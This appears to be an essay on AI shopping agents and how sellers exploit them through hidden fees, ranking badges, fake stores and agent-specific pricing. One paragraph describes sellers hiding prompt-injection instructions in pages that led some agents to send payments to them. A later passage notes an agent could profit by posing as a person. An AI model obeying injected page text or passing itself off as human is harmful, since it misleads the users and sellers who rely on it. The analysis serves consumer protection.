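If the hotel catches 15% of its guests, a room costs $92.50. When avoiding the hidden charge costs $10, an informed guest would pay $102.50 in total, so the honest hotel is the better choice. When avoidance costs $1, the total is $93.50, and the guest stays with the hotel that hides its charge. Cheaper avoidance can therefore help hidden charges survive. They disappear only if agents also reduce the share of people who get caught to below *e*/50. In the model, hotels then advertise the parking price openly, and every guest pays $100 in total.

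Easier avoidance reduces waste, because guests spend less effort avoiding something the hotel could provide for nothing. With 30% of guests caught, that effort costs an average of $7 per guest when *e* is $10, and $0.70 when it is $1. But the same fall in *e* increases the difference between what a caught guest and a careful one pay from $40 to $49.

A loyal agent may therefore serve its user best by choosing the seller with the trap. When 30% of guests are caught, an agent that always avoids the charge pays $86 in total for the room. If it fails with probability *q*, the expected bill is 86 + 50*q*, and the honest hotel is better once *q* exceeds 28%. Many of the agents in the earlier tests failed more often than that, so developers should measure an agent's error rate before letting it pursue the lowest advertised price.

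### What the model assumes

The results depend on competition between sellers. A hotel without competitors nearby can keep the parking income as profit, so agents would mostly reduce its profit and raise other guests' bills less. The model also assumes that everyone books a room somewhere, although some guests caught by the charge would have stayed at home if they had known the full price. It caps the hidden charge at $50, assuming that a higher one would lead to complaints or intervention by the authorities. Guests who learn about one hotel's parking charge are assumed to watch for such charges at every hotel.

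In their model, Gabaix and Laibson assume that sellers can't tell careful buyers from careless ones. They note that a hotel would like to turn careful guests away but typically can't. That assumption was reasonable in 2006, but it may not hold if agents have to identify themselves.

Most buyers can overlook a charge. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2003 study in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. Buyers do learn over time. Another study Gabaix and Laibson cite found that bank customers paid fewer easily overlooked fees the longer they had been with the bank. They expect a hidden charge to be profitable while it is new and to fade as buyers discover it, though companies may have invented another by then. Agents could speed up this cycle, because a developer who teaches an agent about a new charge protects all its users at once.

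Whether hiding a charge is profitable depends on how often agents catch that particular charge. Pre-ticked boxes could become unprofitable because agents reliably untick them, while sellers could still keep a restocking fee on page six of the terms, where agents often miss it.

### The hopeful case

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The Coasean Singularity?*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using a market, such as finding prices and negotiating, shape much of the economy. Agents can do this work at very little cost. One of the five economists worked for Amazon at the time, though they present the views in the chapter as their own.

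They see the best case for agents in markets where companies profit from people's mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. An agent that picks the right contract reduces those profits and sends more customers to companies with better products, which gives companies a reason to invest in what people want instead of in persuading them. Agents could also negotiate more patiently, for example by starting in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental and talking to many owners at once.

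This and the model of hidden charges mostly describe different kinds of charge, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Rosehill sells a bouquet for $24 including delivery, while another florist advertises one for $18 and adds an unavoidable $9 delivery charge at the checkout. A person who sorts by advertised price pays $27, while an agent that compares the totals buys from Rosehill. But if the other florist's $9 charge is instead for an optional vase, the agent removes the vase and buys the $18 bouquet. Comparison by agents therefore rewards honest sellers mainly when the hidden charge is unavoidable.

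Shahidi and colleagues also have doubts, noting that many economists expected the internet to remove price differences between shops, which largely didn't happen. They expect companies to make prices harder to compare and platforms to design information to influence agents. They add that agents may match people so well with particular products that sellers face less direct competition and can keep prices high. They leave the question of whether people gain overall to future evidence.

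The claim that rational agents are unlikely to respond to nudges was too optimistic for most of the agents researchers tested in 2025. It fits newer models better. In the CAVEAT tests, pressure messages had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model still favoured whatever the shop placed near the top.

### What shops did when price comparison became easy

Online shops have faced a similar change before. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small shops that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. They combined hourly prices from May 2000 to May 2001 with sales records from a company that ran two of the shops.

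When one of these shops dropped from first to seventh place on the list, its sales of the cheapest memory fell by 83%. For one common type of memory, a 1% price increase reduced sales by about 25%, mostly because it moved the shop down the list. In the simplest theory of pricing, a seller's profit margin is one divided by this sensitivity to price, so a sensitivity of 25 implies a margin of 4%. Across the four types of memory in the study, the theory implied margins of about 3% to 6%.

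The company's actual average markup on memory was about 12%. Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation, meaning practices that make comparison harder or less damaging to the seller. Some shops listed a memory module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Others offered the cheapest module with no warranty and a 20% return fee. One sent buyers to a page with several upgrades preselected, which they had to untick one by one.

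Many shops used the cheapest module as bait. A high place on the list also increased sales of the better modules, which the list did not rank, because buyers who clicked on the cheapest offer often looked around the shop and bought a better one.

Pricewatch first responded by limiting the charge for basic shipping to $11, and many shops then charged exactly $11. One warned that orders with basic shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked offers by their total price including shipping, which seemed to work for buyers who wanted the basic service. A company whose agent brings shops many customers could have similar power. It could require shops to give the full price in a standard format and rank those that don't at the bottom.

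The study covers one company in an unusual market, so its 12% markup can't be used to predict markups on flowers or hotels. That markup is also fairly low for a shop, which suggests that buyers benefited from price comparison even though sellers recovered part of what they had lost.

Unlike Pricewatch, agents can read warranties, return policies and shipping terms as well as prices. But if checking a florist as thoroughly as the agents checked data brokers costs $0.52, checking 40 florists costs $20.80, which is most of the price of a bouquet. Sellers can increase that cost by spreading their terms over more pages or offering dozens of slightly different packages. Cheaper computation will help the agents, but sellers can also use it to generate more packages.

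When Ellison and Ellison searched for computer memory on Yahoo's shopping site in 2001, the five lowest prices came from merchants who had got the site's search engine to read their price as zero. A person who clicked through could see the real price, which was 50% to 100% higher than the price on Pricewatch.

### Designs aimed at agents

Today's agents read prices more reliably than Yahoo's search engine did, but sellers can still learn what the agents respond to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop on an imitation shopping site. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and badges, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of an agent choosing the product. The table shows their estimates for September 2025, converted into multiples, so 2.0 means a feature doubled the odds and 0.5 means it halved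 them.

| Change to the product | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore position and put price first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Place in the top row | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Message about low stock | 0.8 | 0.8 (could be chance) |
| Price 10% higher | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The badge was by far the most powerful of these features. With ordinary instructions, a product that had it could cost three times as much as an otherwise equal product and be just as likely to sell. When the instructions put price first, the badge could offset a price difference of only about 4%. Users who care mainly about price can therefore limit the badge's effect by saying so in the mandate. The marketplace would also have a lot of influence over what agents buy, since it decides who gets the badge.

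Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label made the agent slightly less likely to choose a product, but in CAVEAT, sponsored placement was the most effective way to mislead GPT-5.6 Sol. The results probably differ because Allouah and colleagues separated the label from the product's position, whereas a sponsored product normally has both the label and a top position. If so, an agent can penalize the label and still buy a product because the advertiser paid to put it at the top.

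These preferences can also change quickly. In August 2025, with the same ordinary instructions, a place in the top row had multiplied the odds by only 1.4. Sellers who want to exploit such preferences have to keep testing, which large companies can afford more easily than an independent florist can.

Sellers can also influence agents through wording. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions on behalf of sellers, small changes sometimes brought large gains in market share. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found that adding quotations and statistics to a website could increase its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%. Some of these changes help buyers. A florist who adds stem length and expected vase life makes it easier for an agent to find the right bouquet. Rewording becomes a problem when it changes the agent's choice without adding useful information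 about the flowers.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, simulated a market in which customers' agents requested offers from the agents of restaurants and home-repair businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could easily find the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

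If agents favored the first offer they received, businesses would compete to answer first and neglect quality. A user's agent could simply wait a minute and compare all the offers it has received. Making agents do this reliably may be harder, since the models in the experiment could have compared offers too.

Sellers can also hide instructions to agents in a page or message, where people wouldn't notice them. This is a form of prompt injection, which works because language models don't reliably separate the user's instructions from the text they read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some models sent all their payments to businesses that used this method, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it. Newer models are generally better at recognising such attacks, but developers shouldn't rely on that alone. Ordinary program code that checks the basket still works whatever text the page contains,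 but it can't catch an instruction that leads the agent to choose the wrong bouquet at a permitted price.

Even a crude offer can work on many models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. If all nine models made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. A user's protection therefore depends heavily on which model the agent uses, and most people have no easy way to check.

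### Fake stores

Fake stores become a bigger risk when people let software choose the shop, though they are outright fraud rather than dark patterns in the usual sense. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops and that agents often can't tell the copies from the originals. The data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites that imitated 60 brands, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026).

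The company Podqi measured how often chatbots lead people to such sites by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand's products and what its regional websites are. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These included sites that impersonated real shops, sites that had taken over the names of closed ones, and sellers of imitations. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

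Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the test covered 6,795 answers. If each chatbot gave a third of them, about 9% of all answers contained a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Focal News reports a higher Podqi figure of more than 18%, but it also counts invalid websites, which may just not work. The rate in everyday use could be lower than either figure, because questions about regional websites produced more risky answers than other questions did. The test also counted answers, not purchases, and some users would have noticed the problem before paying.

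Scammers seem to look for brands that have lost their real website. Android Authority reported that copies of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's online shop appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results after the retailer ceased to exist as an independent business. The researchers who found the copies suspected that scammers were planting pages for language models to pick up.

A fake florist can pass the basket check by offering one bouquet for $28 with free delivery, which satisfies the mandate exactly, and then send nothing. The agent therefore has to vet the shop, for example by checking how long its web address has existed, whether the brand's official accounts link to it and whether it accepts a payment method that allows refunds. It should also ask the user before the first purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

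A stricter agent would buy only from well-known marketplaces. It would avoid most fake stores, but it would also exclude a small florist with a new website and make it easier for the big marketplaces to raise sellers' fees. Small businesses were also at a disadvantage in Podqi's results, where the chatbots were more likely to show a scam site in place of a smaller brand's site than a large brand's.

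### Different prices for agents and people

A shop that recognises agents can also charge them a different price. It is unclear how many shops do this, but economic theory suggests whether that price would be higher or lower.

Agents that compare prices carefully should pay less. Suppose a bouquet costs the florist $20. If agents are as sensitive to price as the buyers on Pricewatch, the simple rule gives a margin of 4% and a price of $20.83. If people who shop for themselves have a sensitivity of only 4, the margin is 25% and they pay $26.67. But if the agent takes the first offer it receives, as the models did in the Microsoft simulation, the florist has no reason to offer a discount and may charge it more.

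The information an agent reveals also affects the price its user pays. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to give companies much more detailed information about what people want, which would make personalised pricing easier. This can help some buyers, because a seller may offer a discount to someone who would otherwise buy nothing. But a seller that learns a buyer's spending limit can charge more, so the agent should keep that limit private.

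Website owners can also charge agents for access, using a system from the internet company Cloudflare that bills automated visitors for each page they request. At an assumed one cent per page, reading 88 pages of search results would cost $0.88. That is negligible for someone buying a laptop, but it is about 3% of the price of a $28 bouquet, and a few such charges could make an agent stop comparing products early.

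The hotel example assumes that sellers can't identify careful buyers. If hotels could recognise agents, agent users might pay more and other guests less. Suppose 70% of guests use agents that avoid the $50 parking charge, and the other 30% pay it. If hotels can't tell the two groups apart, a room costs $85, agent users pay $86 including the cost of avoidance, and everyone else pays $135. If hotels can recognise agents and compete equally hard for both groups, they have to charge agent users $100 for the room, because these guests never pay for parking. For other guests, the room price falls to $50 and the total bill to $100.

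Agent users would lose a $14 advantage, and people without agents would save $35. An agent would then gain by posing as a person, since it could book the $50 room and avoid the parking charge. This gives sellers another reason to demand that agents identify themselves, which in this case would also benefit people without agents. But that benefit depends on hotels competing as hard for people as for agents. They may not, since people compare less, and hotels could then keep much of the $35 as profit.

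Existing law covers these practices only partly. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they personalise a price by automated means. New York has had a similar rule since late 2025. Neither rule clearly applies to a price that depends only on whether the visitor is a person or a program.

### Who stays unprotected

In the hotel example, people without a good agent pay the most. Some can't afford one, some don't trust a company with their card details and messages, and some have never heard of AI agents. They may also be easier to manipulate. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, people with less education were more likely to give in to mild dark patterns.

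As agents spread, the buyers caught by manipulative design will increasingly include people who have agents, but weak ones. The open model that Li and colleagues trained, for example, could run on a user's own computer but chose products far less well than the strongest commercial models. Someone who chooses such an agent for privacy, or a free one to save money, could end up subsidising people with better agents.

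As more people use agents, those without them pay more for as long as hiding charges remains profitable. In the hotel example, if avoiding the hidden charge costs $1, hotels keep hiding it until only 2% of guests pay it, and those guests pay almost $149 in total. If the share falls further, hotels stop hiding the charge and everyone pays $100. Wide adoption of agents could therefore eventually help people who have none, but they would see no gradual improvement before sellers stop hiding charges.

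A cap on the hidden charge would help them sooner. If the law capped the parking charge at $10 and 30% of guests still got caught, the room would cost $97 and the caught guests would pay $107 in total instead of $135. Singapore had a similar rule that capped hotels' markup on international phone calls at 30 Singapore cents. Gabaix and Laibson are wary of such caps because they think they are often counterproductive and can do great unintended harm. They are also unsure about compulsory disclosure, since a bank account can have so many fees that no single number summarises them.

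A trick is easier to ban when it has no honest use. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive already bars shops from charging for extras that buyers accepted only through a pre-ticked box, and regulators can enforce this without deciding what parking or a vase should cost. A florist that obeys the rule loses income from people who would have overlooked the box for a vase, so it probably charges a little more for some bouquets. Careful shoppers and agent users pay that higher price too, but people without agents no longer pay for a vase they didn't choose.
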